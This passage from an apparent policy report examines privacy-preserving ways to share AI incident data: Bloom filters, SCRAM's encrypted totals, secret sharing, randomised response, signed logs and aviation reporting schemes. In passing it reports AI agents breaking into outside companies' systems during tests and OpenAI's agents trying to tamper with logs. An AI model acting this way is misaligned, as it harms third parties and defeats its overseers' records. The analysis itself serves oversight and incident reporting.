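A rate of 0.8% can still produce mostly wrong hits. Suppose a unit tests 10,000 suspects and its partner really has files on 20 of them. The unit gets 20 correct hits and about 82 false ones, so four hits in five are wrong. A larger filter solves this cheaply:

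| Bits for 1,000 records | Hash functions | False-match rate | False hits from 10,000 unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3 | 15% | About 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.8% | About 80 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 0.007% | Fewer than 1 |

Ma3tch lets each organisation set its filter's false-positive rate, from about one in 1,000 to one in seven or even higher. A sender may prefer a less accurate filter because, at one in seven, a partner that tests a name out of curiosity cannot conclude much from a hit. But the sender also gets more formal requests about people it has never heard of.

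Anyone who knows a Bloom filter's length and number of hash functions can also estimate how many records went into it by counting the 1s. For example, a 10,000-bit filter with 7 hash functions contains about 1,000 records if half its bits are 1s. A unit that wanted to hide the size of its caseload would have to add invented records.

A miss is more reliable than a hit, but it doesn't prove that the sender has no record of the suspect. A suspect who used an alias with one bank will not match, and neither will one whose name the two units spelled too differently for the software to reconcile. The sender may also have left some records out of the filter or not updated it for months. A miss therefore covers only the records that the sender chose to include on the day it built the filter, and a partner would need to know that date and the kinds of record included to interpret it.

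### The current state of FIU.net

FIU.net still matches records across borders, but it is unclear whether it still uses Ma3tch. *EU Upgrades Financial-Intelligence Sharing Portal* (Couvée) reports that the network dates from 2002 and serves the national units of the EU's 27 members and Norway. The EU's police agency, Europol, also uses it. A new version with faster cross-matching went live on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). FCInet still describes Ma3tch as a core part of its system.

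*Protected channels of communication* (2024), an article of the European Union's latest money laundering directive, gives financial intelligence units the right to cross-match data "on a hit/no-hit basis" but doesn't specify a method. Filters would meet that requirement, and so would a central service that compared the units' lists and returned only a yes or no.

The European Commission must also transfer FIU.net to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) by 10 July 2027, under the European Union's *Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024). Transparency International EU expects AMLA to be fully operational in 2028 (*FIUs EU institutional framework*, 2026). In July 2026 AMLA (2026) finalised common templates for the requests and replies that units send each other, which should speed up the step after a hit, though full integration with FIU.net is not due until July 2028.

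Under the EU's Prüm II regulation, adopted in 2024, police forces will be able to search national databases of DNA profiles, fingerprints and facial images through a central router. The router forwards an officer's query to the databases, collects the replies and returns them in ranked order, without building a central copy of the data. Because computers do the answering, each country could return an explicit "no match" with almost no effort, which FinCEN's human contacts cannot do.

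| | Broadcast under section 314(a) | Filters with Ma3tch |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the building | The suspect's name | A scrambled summary of the holder's records |
| Who searches | Every institution on the list | The unit with the question |
| Who learns of a match | FinCEN and the agency that asked | Only the unit with the question |
| What the absence of a match means | The institution found nothing or did not search | The person is not in the records included |
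| What it depends on | A complete list of contacts | A common format and recent filters |

### Broadcasting to AI developers

A broadcast would suit cases in which a victim has evidence of an attack but does not know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. A regulator could have sent every developer the network addresses the attack came from, the dates, and the names of any files the agent left behind. These details would have needed to be exact, because AI developers connect to Hugging Face every day for ordinary reasons. OpenAI could then have searched its logs for them and replied within days.

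Such a system needs a complete list of developers with a named contact at each. FinCEN can maintain its list because banks have supervisors. A bank gives its contact's details through its regulator and must report any changes, and examiners check that it is receiving the requests. AI developers have no such supervisor. New York's register of large developers will provide a partial list from January 2027, and the industry groups could add some names. A complete list would also have to include testing firms such as Irregular and companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

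Even FinCEN sends its section 314(a) requests to only a small fraction of the roughly 324,000 institutions and other filers that report to it. Querying an incomplete list can still produce useful answers, as long as the asker does not assume that institutions left off the list have no record.

The search period would also need care. Six months is reasonable for bank transactions, because banks have to record them anyway. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion in August 2026, but the intrusion had happened in January, so a six-month search requested in August would have missed it. A longer period would help only if developers had kept the logs, which no general rule requires.

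Like Sentinel's insurers, banks have an easier question to answer, because a match reveals something about a customer, not the bank. Broadcasts to AI developers should therefore work best for questions about users, such as whether a person who tried to get help with a nerve agent from one company's model also has an account with another. A regulator asking about a developer's own models would need the examinations and penalties more than FinCEN does.

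### Where filters would help, and where they fail

Filters suit items that are exactly the same wherever they appear, such as access keys, which are long random strings. In the UK institute's test, an agent running on an OpenAI model reused a key that another laboratory's agent had left in public. If every developer shared a filter of the keys its agents had handled, a cloud company investigating a misused key could test it against each filter and see which developers to ask. Nobody could use the filters to discover a key they did not already have, because there are far too many possible keys to guess. Developers could build these filters fairly easily, because many services issue keys in a recognisable format that software can find in a log.

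Abusive accounts are a harder case. A developer that bans someone for trying to make malware could put the person's email address into a filter, and other developers could check their own customers against it. But a partner could guess or buy millions of email addresses and test them all, and a very accurate filter would then reveal most of the banned users among them.

A less accurate filter would protect those users but overwhelm the staff who check the hits. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a developer with 10 million customers would get about 82,000 false hits from each partner's filter. A filter with 40,000 bits and 28 hash functions for the same 1,000 addresses would probably produce none. The developer would do better to use the accurate filter and limit who receives it. It should also ask the other company about a hit before acting on it, because a hit alone does not justify closing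 an account.

Filters fail for behaviour that people describe in words. One developer might record that "the agent gained access to a third-party server" and another that "the model broke into an outside company's system". Hash functions turn these into unrelated positions, so the two entries would not match even if they described the same event. Software can standardise the spelling of a name, but it cannot reliably reduce every account of a break-in to the same wording. Methods that compare meanings instead of exact text have to keep more of the original content, which weakens the secrecy the filter is meant to provide.

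The method would still not work if standard codes replaced the descriptions. If every developer recorded a break-in as "access without permission", a filter could show only whether a developer had at least one, and the regulator could find that out by asking. A filter is useful when there are a great many possible items and few organisations hold each one, as with bank customers or access keys. But whether a model can give serious help with a biological weapon is a single question, and only a few developers might answer yes, so a regulator can write to all of them and insist on a reply.

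## Adding up incidents without revealing them in the SCRAM project

A developer might refuse to tell a regulator how many break-ins its models had caused, yet agree to add that number to an industry total if nobody else could see it. Sentinel does not offer this, because the Operations Center receives each insurer's summary separately. Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), a system built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets organisations pool data on the cyberattacks they have suffered without showing it to one another or to MIT. It reveals only the combined figures.

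SCRAM uses secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that let several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data hidden. Andrew Lo, an economist on the SCRAM team, had earlier proposed using these methods in finance. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) wanted the public to see risk building up across the financial system without any firm giving away trade secrets. They point out that before 2010 even AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to report their leverage to any regulator.

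### The 2020 round

The team described its first computation in *SCRAM*, a journal article by de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020). According to the MIT News article *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, contributed data on 50 security incidents. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, puts the number of firms at six. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which may explain the difference.

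The companies described their network defences using a standard list of nearly 200 security measures. They also listed their financial losses from attacks over two years and the failed defences behind each loss.

Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* describes how SCRAM added up companies' answers without revealing them. Each company encrypted its answers and sent them to a central server. The server added them up using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result stayed encrypted until every company had applied its own secret key. Since the companies agreed to unlock only the result, their individual answers stayed hidden. However, any company could block the result for everyone by withholding its key.

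Staff had to enter data into the prototype by hand on computers with no network connection, and the system could only count and add.

Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate over unauthorised ports (the numbered channels that programs use on a network), and managing security logs badly. Yet every company had said it blocked unauthorised ports. Some may have overrated their defences, or the blocks may have had gaps, but the totals could not show which.

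### Later rounds

MIT hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies to estimate what each kind of failure was likely to cost. Many firms had wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data. The largest later round seems to have involved local governments instead. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) used data from 83 municipalities and recommended an early focus on security education and incident response. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the municipalities' ratings of their own security, which averaged 84 out of 100 for backups but only 21 for incident response.

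Reynolds and colleagues then ran a round with 25 large American firms from one industry's information-sharing group. They asked each firm:

- how fully it had implemented each of 22 security measures;
- how many incidents had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023;
- how much it had lost in total, and which size band the losses fell into;
- which measures had failed in each incident, up to a maximum of five.

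Every firm filled in a spreadsheet with the same layout, and the platform added each cell across all 25 copies. The same method can count firms. For example, if each firm enters 1 in the "fully implemented" cell when it has fully implemented a measure and 0 when it has not, the total is the number of firms that have fully implemented it.

Three firms had suffered four incidents between them, with total losses of $580,000, or an average of $145,000 per incident. The average rate was 0.064 incidents per firm per year. The participants had expected much larger losses, and several suspected selection bias, since firms that volunteer for such a study are probably more careful about security than most.

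Each firm received a spreadsheet where it could privately enter its own figures and compare itself with the group. This gave firms a practical reason to take part, but the comparison was rough. To estimate how much weak security adds to losses, the researchers fitted a curve through three points. None of the sums linked a loss to the security level of the firm that suffered it, so the researchers had to assume where on the curve each loss belonged. They could not go back to the records to check, because SCRAM users have to choose every sum in advance.

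The spreadsheet method would suit some questions about AI incidents. Developers could fill in a sheet with one row for each outside testing firm, entering 1 if any of their models had broken into a real system during that firm's tests. In August 2026 the row for Irregular could have added up to four, and developers would have learned that they shared a supplier problem without admitting anything publicly. But the row would have to exist beforehand. A regulator would also not know which four developers to question, so the total is better for spotting a trend or a common fault than for holding anyone to account.

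### Adding three counts in secret

SCRAM's encryption uses advanced mathematics, but a simpler method, additive secret sharing, also produces a total without revealing the individual numbers. Suppose developers A, B and C have had 2, 0 and 1 break-ins. They do all their sums modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 106 becomes 5.

Each developer splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random from 0 to 100 and sets the third so that all three add up to its count modulo 101. A, whose count is 2, picks 81 and 86. Its third share must be 37, because 81 + 86 + 37 = 204, which is 2 modulo 101. Each developer keeps one share and sends a different one to each of the other two developers.

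| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count | 37 | 81 | 86 | 204 → 2 |
| Shares of B's count | 64 | 19 | 18 | 101 → 0 |
| Shares of C's count | 5 | 72 | 25 | 102 → 1 |
| Column sum, modulo 101 | 106 → 5 | 172 → 71 | 129 → 28 | 104 → 3 |

Each developer then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. A announces 5, B announces 71 and C announces 28. These make 104, or 3 modulo 101, which is the correct total.

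B can't use the share it received from A, 81, to guess A's count. If A had suffered 9 break-ins instead of 2, it could have sent out the same shares and kept 44 instead of 37. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, since a total of 104 break-ins would also come out as 3.

The developer that announces last can cheat. Once C has heard 5 and 71, it can work out the total before anyone else and then refuse to announce its own number, or announce 27 and make the total look like 2. The developers can prevent anyone from changing their number by exchanging sealed versions before anyone opens one, though C could still refuse to open its own.

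According to Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, methods of this kind need little computing but a lot of communication, which usually limits them to three or four parties. But a single addition needs little communication, since ten developers would exchange only 90 shares. SCRAM's central server makes more sense for large spreadsheets and many participants.

### What the total gives away

A had two of the three break-ins, so it learns that B and C had one between them. B had none, so it learns that A and C had three, and C learns that A and B had two. If B and C share their counts, they can work out A's. Better encryption would not prevent these inferences, because they follow from the total. The UN (2023) handbook on these techniques distinguishes between protecting data during a computation and protecting the information that comes out. Encrypted computation protects only the data during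 the computation, so protecting the output requires other methods.

SCRAM's results have this problem. Three firms reported losses in the 25-firm round. Two lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and the third lost between $5,000 and $50,000. The total was $580,000, so the two larger losses add up to at least $530,000, and the largest was at least $265,000.

The breakdown by security measure narrows things further. The platform had split the cost of each incident equally among the measures that failed. It attributed $325,000 to poor checks on employees' skills, $90,000 to training, $75,000 to each of two backup measures and $15,000 to missing multifactor authentication, which asks users for more than a password. These figures would all fit if the three firms had lost the following amounts:

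| Firm | Loss | Measures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| X | $325,000, over two incidents | Checks on skills |
| Y | $225,000 | Training and both backup measures, $75,000 each |
| Z | $30,000 | Training and multifactor authentication, $15,000 each |

Other combinations would fit too, so this is only a guess. But a competitor that already knew one of the firms had lost its backups could make a much better one. In the 2024 MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty approached the problem systematically with linear programming, which can find the highest and lowest values each hidden number could have, given the published totals. Magrefty concluded that SCRAM's results revealed sensitive information about individual participants.

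The leak would be worse among AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement added up how many of them had a model that passed a given test of biological weapons skills, and the total was one. The company with that model would learn that it was ahead of its rivals, which is commercially valuable information. Repeating the question can also expose a developer. If the total number of incidents rises from 3 to 5 when a fourth developer joins, and the other three have had no new incidents, the newcomer must have had two.

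An asker could reveal less by releasing only whether the total was above a threshold, such as five. Secure multiparty computation can make this comparison, but it takes more computation and communication than addition.

### Letting a coin answer

Randomised response instead uses chance to hide each answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Karmakar and Ghosh (2025) explain in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* that organisations now also use it to generate synthetic data from people's real yes-or-no records.

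Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of developers have had a break-in. Each developer privately tosses two coins. If both land tails, it answers the question "Have you had no break-ins?" Otherwise it answers "Have you had a break-in?" The regulator sees only a yes or a no and cannot tell which question the developer answered.

Let p be the chance of answering the real question, here 0.75, and let π be the true share of developers with a break-in. Those developers say yes with probability p, and the others say yes with probability 1 − p. The expected share of yes answers, L, is therefore:

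L = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (L − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If five of ten developers say yes, L is 0.5 and the estimate is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5, so about half of them have had a break-in. The standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to throw the estimate off, is:

√(L(1 − L)/n) / (2p − 1) = √(0.25/10) / 0.5 ≈ 0.32

An error of 32 percentage points makes the answer useless, because a 95% confidence interval would run from below 0% to above 100%. If only one developer said yes, the estimate would be −30%. The formula assumes the ten developers are a random sample from a larger group, but even if they are the whole industry, the coin flips alone cause an error of about 27 points.

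Changing p does not solve the problem. Setting p to 0.6 would protect each developer better, but the standard error would rise to 79 points. At 0.75 the protection is modest, since a yes raises the chance that a developer has had a break-in from 50% to 75%, and it would still take 400 developers to bring the standard error down to 5 points.

Randomised response would also make lying harder to punish. The European Commission could hardly fine a developer for a false "no" if the developer could attribute that answer to a coin toss.

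It might work better for surveying many people. With 1,000 employees of AI companies, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a regulator could estimate fairly well how many had seen an incident that their employer had not reported. No employee's answer would prove anything, which might reassure people whom California's whistleblower law does not protect.

Researchers around SCRAM have looked for methods better suited to small groups. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) developed "deniable privacy" for SCRAM's counts because the project had few contributors and its results could not tolerate much random noise. Magrefty proposed either turning each number into a series of yes-or-no questions and randomising the answers, or grouping similar values and publishing only a summary of each group. Even with these methods, almost any accurate statistic about a group of three or six reveals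 something about its members.

### A hidden answer can still be false

The cryptography can't ensure that the answers it hides are true. If A had entered 0 instead of 2, the total would have been 1 and nothing in the calculation would have looked wrong. A could also have hidden its own break-ins and cancelled out C's by entering 100, which has the same effect as entering −1 modulo 101.

SCRAM's participants supplied their own data, and the researchers could not clean it because they could not see it. By the 25-firm round, the researchers had added an automatic check that ran before upload. Such a check might catch a badly formatted spreadsheet, but it would not catch a company that underestimated its losses.

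Hiding the answers could make developers either more or less honest. A company worried about lawsuits might be more willing to admit a break-in if nobody could trace the answer back to it, which would raise h, the chance of admitting an incident it has found. But outsiders could no longer compare its answer with other evidence. After the Wall Street Journal reported Google's three break-ins, anyone could have seen that a public "none" from Google was false, but nobody would have noticed a zero from Google inside an encrypted total.

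SCRAM's firms had little reason to lie, since they were volunteers and no regulator was involved. AI developers might expect a high total to bring tougher rules for all of them, which would give each some reason to understate its own number.

### Tying the answer to the records

One partial remedy is to make logs harder to alter. The computer that runs a test can sign each log entry with a code that only the holder of a secret key could produce. It can also add to each entry a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Deleting or changing an entry then leaves a hash that no longer matches. If the developer also sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it cannot later rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

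This would help against models that tamper with logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, as long as the agents could not reach the key. It would not help with an incident in an intact log that nobody had searched. Anthropic still had the transcripts of its January intrusion, but its first search left them out. With a signed list of every test run, an outsider could have compared the number of runs on the list with the 141,006 that Anthropic searched and asked about the rest.

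Developers could also commit to their data before the sum is computed. Each developer would publish a fingerprint of its records mixed with a random number, which reveals nothing about the records but prevents the developer from swapping them later. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A developer could prove that its entry was between 0 and 50, which would rule out the trick with 100, and that its entry equalled the number of committed records with the code "access without permission".

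A proof like this doesn't show that the codes are correct. If the developer's software labelled a break-in as a failed attempt, the proof would be valid but the count would be wrong. Ideally the developer would prove that an agreed classifier was run on every transcript and produced the codes, but proving this cryptographically for a large AI model is likely to take far more computation than running the model.

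Secure hardware could be a cheaper substitute. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can hide data from the machine's owner and confirm to outsiders which program it ran. A developer could run the agreed classifier inside one and release only the count. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues are wary of this hardware because users have to trust the manufacturer and researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities. They preferred encryption, and they avoided manual entry errors by drawing the data from a common threat-sharing program that organisations already used. Their system, like SCRAM, still depends on organisations recording incidents correctly.

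*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields. The participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked secure hardware for protecting models and data fourth in importance, and ways of auditing AI companies seventh. Several authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, and they acknowledge that it sells audits and could gain from some of the recommendations.

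### Checking from outside

An auditor could check part of what went into the total by reading a random sample of transcripts. This would catch common coding errors, but break-ins are too rare to find reliably this way.

It would be better to choose developers at random and check each one thoroughly. Suppose an auditor picks one of ten developers every quarter, repeats that developer's search under a confidentiality agreement, and compares the result with the number in the developer's sealed envelope. A developer that lied every time would have a 57% chance of being picked at least once in two years. The regulator would learn nothing about the others, and no developer could know when its turn would come. This kind of audit works only if the auditor searches better than the developer did, so the auditor might start with test runs that had an open internet connection.

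Evidence from outside the company can also expose a false total. *Cryptographic Data Privacy for Mobility Management* (2021) describes a protocol for a city that wants statistics from a few transport companies without seeing their records. Many methods for detecting dishonesty assume that most participants are honest, which is unrealistic with so few companies, according to the paper. The protocol combines cryptography with the city's own roadside measurements, so a company's figures have to agree with traffic the city can observe.

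Reports from victims of AI incidents could serve the same purpose as the roadside measurements. Suppose three companies told a regulator that AI agents had broken into their systems, but the developers' encrypted total for the same period was one. At least one developer must have missed or hidden something, unless the agents belonged to someone outside the group. The total would not show which developer was responsible, but if all the developers had sealed their records beforehand, an auditor could open them one at a time until the missing break-ins turned up.

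## Aviation and the incentive to report honestly

Encryption can keep a developer's count of break-ins secret, but it can't ensure that the count is accurate. American aviation has worked on getting honest reports since the 1970s, mainly by reducing the consequences pilots and airlines face for admitting a mistake.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, crashed into a mountain after a misunderstanding between the crew and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. *Secret is safe*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had told the US aviation regulator,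 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA, presumably because it also punishes pilots, and suggested sending them to NASA, which does not. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started in April 1976 and averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days.

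This is good evidence that protection raises reporting. But the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the immunity and how much from the new recipient.

By the end of 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them in that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The growth in reports overstates the increase in candour, because airlines now forward copies of reports from their own programmes. The yearly total also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is not evidence of a matching improvement in safety.

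Each report form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It groups reports of the same event into one record before it removes other identifying details (in published reports, the airport often becomes "ZZZ") and destroys the originals. Grouping avoids double counting, which would be a problem for anyone adding up AI developers' replies.

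The drawback is that nobody can go back to the reporter with questions that arise later. Government agencies can still ask ASRS staff to analyse the reports, which usually takes two to ten working days.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA can also act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw the plane at the wrong altitude. It may then record a violation, but it will not fine a pilot who reported to NASA, or suspend their licence, if they meet the four conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

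| Condition for a pilot | How it might work for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Leaving a test environment online by mistake would probably qualify, but switching off a model's safeguards might not |
| It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence | Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as an accident |
| No FAA enforcement case has found a violation in the past five years | A single finding could leave a large developer without protection for years |
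| The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it | A developer that never searched its logs could miss the deadline |

The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which an airman lost the waiver because a judge found that the conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears such appeals, upheld the finding. AI companies would have plenty of room to argue over the same distinction. For example, OpenAI deliberately turned off some of its models' safeguards but did not intend the models to attack Hugging Face.

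The words "should have known" would matter even more. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August and would presumably have counted the ten days from then. A regulator could argue that they began in July, when a complete search would have found the intrusion.

### Records the pilot does not choose

Airlines run two further kinds of programme. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report their own violations to the airline, and a committee that includes an FAA inspector reviews the reports. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data that the aircraft records automatically, such as speed and height during landing. A pilot can leave a bad landing out of an ASAP report, but it will still be in the FOQA data.

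*Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process* (Chidester, 2007) describes a system that NASA and a group of airlines had built by 2006 to query both kinds of record without collecting them. Each airline kept a server on its own premises. Once a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives approved a question, a central server at NASA sent it out. Each airline's server returned a summary and logged the search so that the airline could check what others had looked for. By the end of April 2006 five airlines were adding about 50,000 flights a month.

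This system led to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs it. AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) reports that the airlines at first kept the source data and sent MITRE only encrypted totals without names. Members could compare themselves with the industry, which gave airlines a reason to join.

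The case for pooling information had become clear after a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and crashed. An FAA study found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, an FAA official, thought no single airline's database would have shown more than one. The study supports a central registry more than querying, because most of its 5.4 million records were already in government databases. But nobody had searched those databases for wrong-runway departures until after the crash, so they had not prevented it.

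### Why ASIAS moved the data to one host

ASIAS later gave up the distributed design, and the change seems to have been gradual. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) still describes analysts accessing the airlines' data over a network. By 2015, according to AeroSafety World, operators were sending their data to MITRE, which stored it.

The most likely reason is that analysts wanted to combine different records of the same flight. In the 2006 system, a flight's record kept only the month, the airports and runways, and the aircraft model. That was enough to count unstable landings at an airport, but not to find the radar track, the weather and the pilot's report for a particular landing. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* quotes the FAA as saying that without this ability analysts could not measure how specific factors affected a flight. The members agreed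 to combine data flight by flight in 2015. The article says that a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide landings was possible only with the combined data.

Sentinel is also moving towards a central platform, but its regulator will be able to analyse the data directly. In ASIAS, MITRE holds the data, the FAA cannot see figures for individual operators, and the public cannot get them through freedom-of-information requests to the FAA. AI regulators could copy the ASIAS arrangement if they ever needed to match one developer's transcripts with a testing firm's network logs.

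### What the FAA gave up for candour

ASIAS began with four, seven or eleven airlines, depending on the source, and has grown to 46, which carry out over 99% of US airline operations (McCollum, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*). NBAA (2017), the business aviation association, reported that in ten years there had been no known security breach, no enforcement case arising from the data and no airline that had left over privacy. Protection alone doesn't explain the growth, since the FAA also pressed airlines to set up voluntary programmes after a fatal crash in 2009.

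In return, the FAA accepted limits on what its staff could see. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported that inspectors could not use the confidential data when overseeing airlines. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS, 74% said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that they still could not see those trends.

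Even accident investigators at the NTSB must apply for ASIAS data case by case, and the ASIAS board decides whether they can publish what they learn. If a jet ran off a runway because the crew reacted late, the NTSB could not use ASIAS totals to compare that crew with the industry norm, according to a 2013 article in AeroSafety World.

Critics also worry that protection shields offenders. In 2009 the inspector general found that poor guidance had allowed "potential abuse" of ASAP and told the FAA to stress that the programme was not an amnesty (Trautvetter, 2009). The inspector general also wanted the FAA to build a central database of all ASAP reports to look for national trends.

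Like the dabigatran reports, voluntary aviation reports cannot give reliable rates. ASIAS therefore uses ASAP reports to follow trends and calculates rates from FOQA data, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But in 2013 FOQA covered only about 41% of US airline operations, and one airline captured only 60 to 75% of its data because it lacked the staff to download the rest. AI developers have similar records in employees' reports, which resemble ASAP reports, and automatic logs of agents' network connections, which resemble FOQA data.

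### When disclosure pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) explains why a promise of leniency can produce reports. Suppose someone who breaks a rule and stays silent has a probability q of paying a fine F. If the enforcer offers a guaranteed fine just below qF to anyone who confesses, rule-breakers prefer to confess. The expected fine for breaking the rule barely falls, so the deterrent barely weakens, and the enforcer saves money because it only has to investigate people who have not confessed.

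AI developers face a similar choice. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer 20, in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, while discovery by someone else costs it 60. The units could be millions of dollars. If q is the chance of discovery, silence costs 60q on average, so a developer that cares only about cost will disclose if:

60q > 20, or q > 1/3

When the chance of discovery, q, is 0.2, silence costs the developer 12 on average and disclosure costs 20, so the developer stays silent. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of disclosure to 10, the developer discloses, because disclosure now costs less than silence whenever q is above 1/6. Without a safe harbour, a regulator would have to raise q above 1/3, or the cost of discovery above 100, to get the same result. Kaplow and Shavell would set the cost of disclosure just below 12, so 10 is a little more generous than necessary.

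A regulator may not be able to cut the cost that far by itself. If the 20 consists of 5 in fines, 7 in lawsuits and 8 in bad publicity, waiving the fines lowers the threshold only to 1/4, and the developer still doesn't report. Lawmakers would also have to limit how the report can be used in court, or the regulator would have to keep it confidential.

### What raises the chance of discovery

Victims put little pressure on AI developers to report incidents, since they may not notice a break-in, as in Anthropic's case. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Anthropic's decision to disclose is harder to explain with this model of incentives. It may have expected Irregular or a journalist to reveal the break-ins, or it may have thought it owed the victims an explanation, a motive the model leaves out.

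An incident is more likely to reach a journalist when more employees know about it. Suppose that each employee who knows independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter. With 41 such employees, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴¹, or about 34%, which is enough to make disclosure worthwhile for the developer even without a safe harbour. With a safe harbour, 19 employees would be enough. Employees talk to each other, so their decisions are not really independent, but the example shows why whistleblower protection and a safe harbour work well together. Stronger protection for staff raises the chance of a leak, and the safe harbour lowers the chance needed to make disclosure worthwhile.

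The first developer to disclose an incident gets the most publicity. OpenAI's announcement in July brought letters from Congress, a Senate inquiry and an investigation by California's attorney general. When Google confirmed its break-ins in September, they were the latest in a series. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for a rival to disclose first.

A federated query with a single deadline could remove much of that advantage. If a developer loses 20 by disclosing alone but only 10 by disclosing on the same day as three rivals, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/6 without any legal protection. This works only if each developer expects the others to answer honestly, because one that expects its rivals to deny everything still expects to lose 20 by disclosing.

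### Why rivals keep quiet

Companies also have a reason to let others do the sharing. In the model that Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn present in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, but each is tempted to use the others' information without contributing any. Without a further incentive, sharing breaks down and firms spend too little on security overall.

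Suppose each of four developers knows about a different faulty supplier. A developer that warns the others loses 6 units, and each of the other three gains 4. If all four send warnings, each gains 12 and loses 6, for a net gain of 6. But a developer that stays silent while the others share gains the full 12. Whatever the others do, a developer is 6 better off staying silent, so if all of them reason this way, nobody shares anything.

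Excluding companies that don't contribute would change the result, because they would then gain nothing by keeping quiet. ASIAS partly excludes non-contributors. Operators must keep supplying at least one type of data to be members, and only members can use the comparison tools, though Rosenkrans notes that other airlines still get most of the findings. The Frontier Model Forum could likewise share its members' warnings only with companies that contribute some of their own.

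Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They found that sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes. AI models from different developers are often close substitutes, so by this reasoning their developers should gain a good deal from sharing. But both papers are about firms defending their own computers against attackers. A developer that reports that its model broke into another company's systems is admitting its own failure, so it has more to lose by sharing.

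### Penalties and the decision to search

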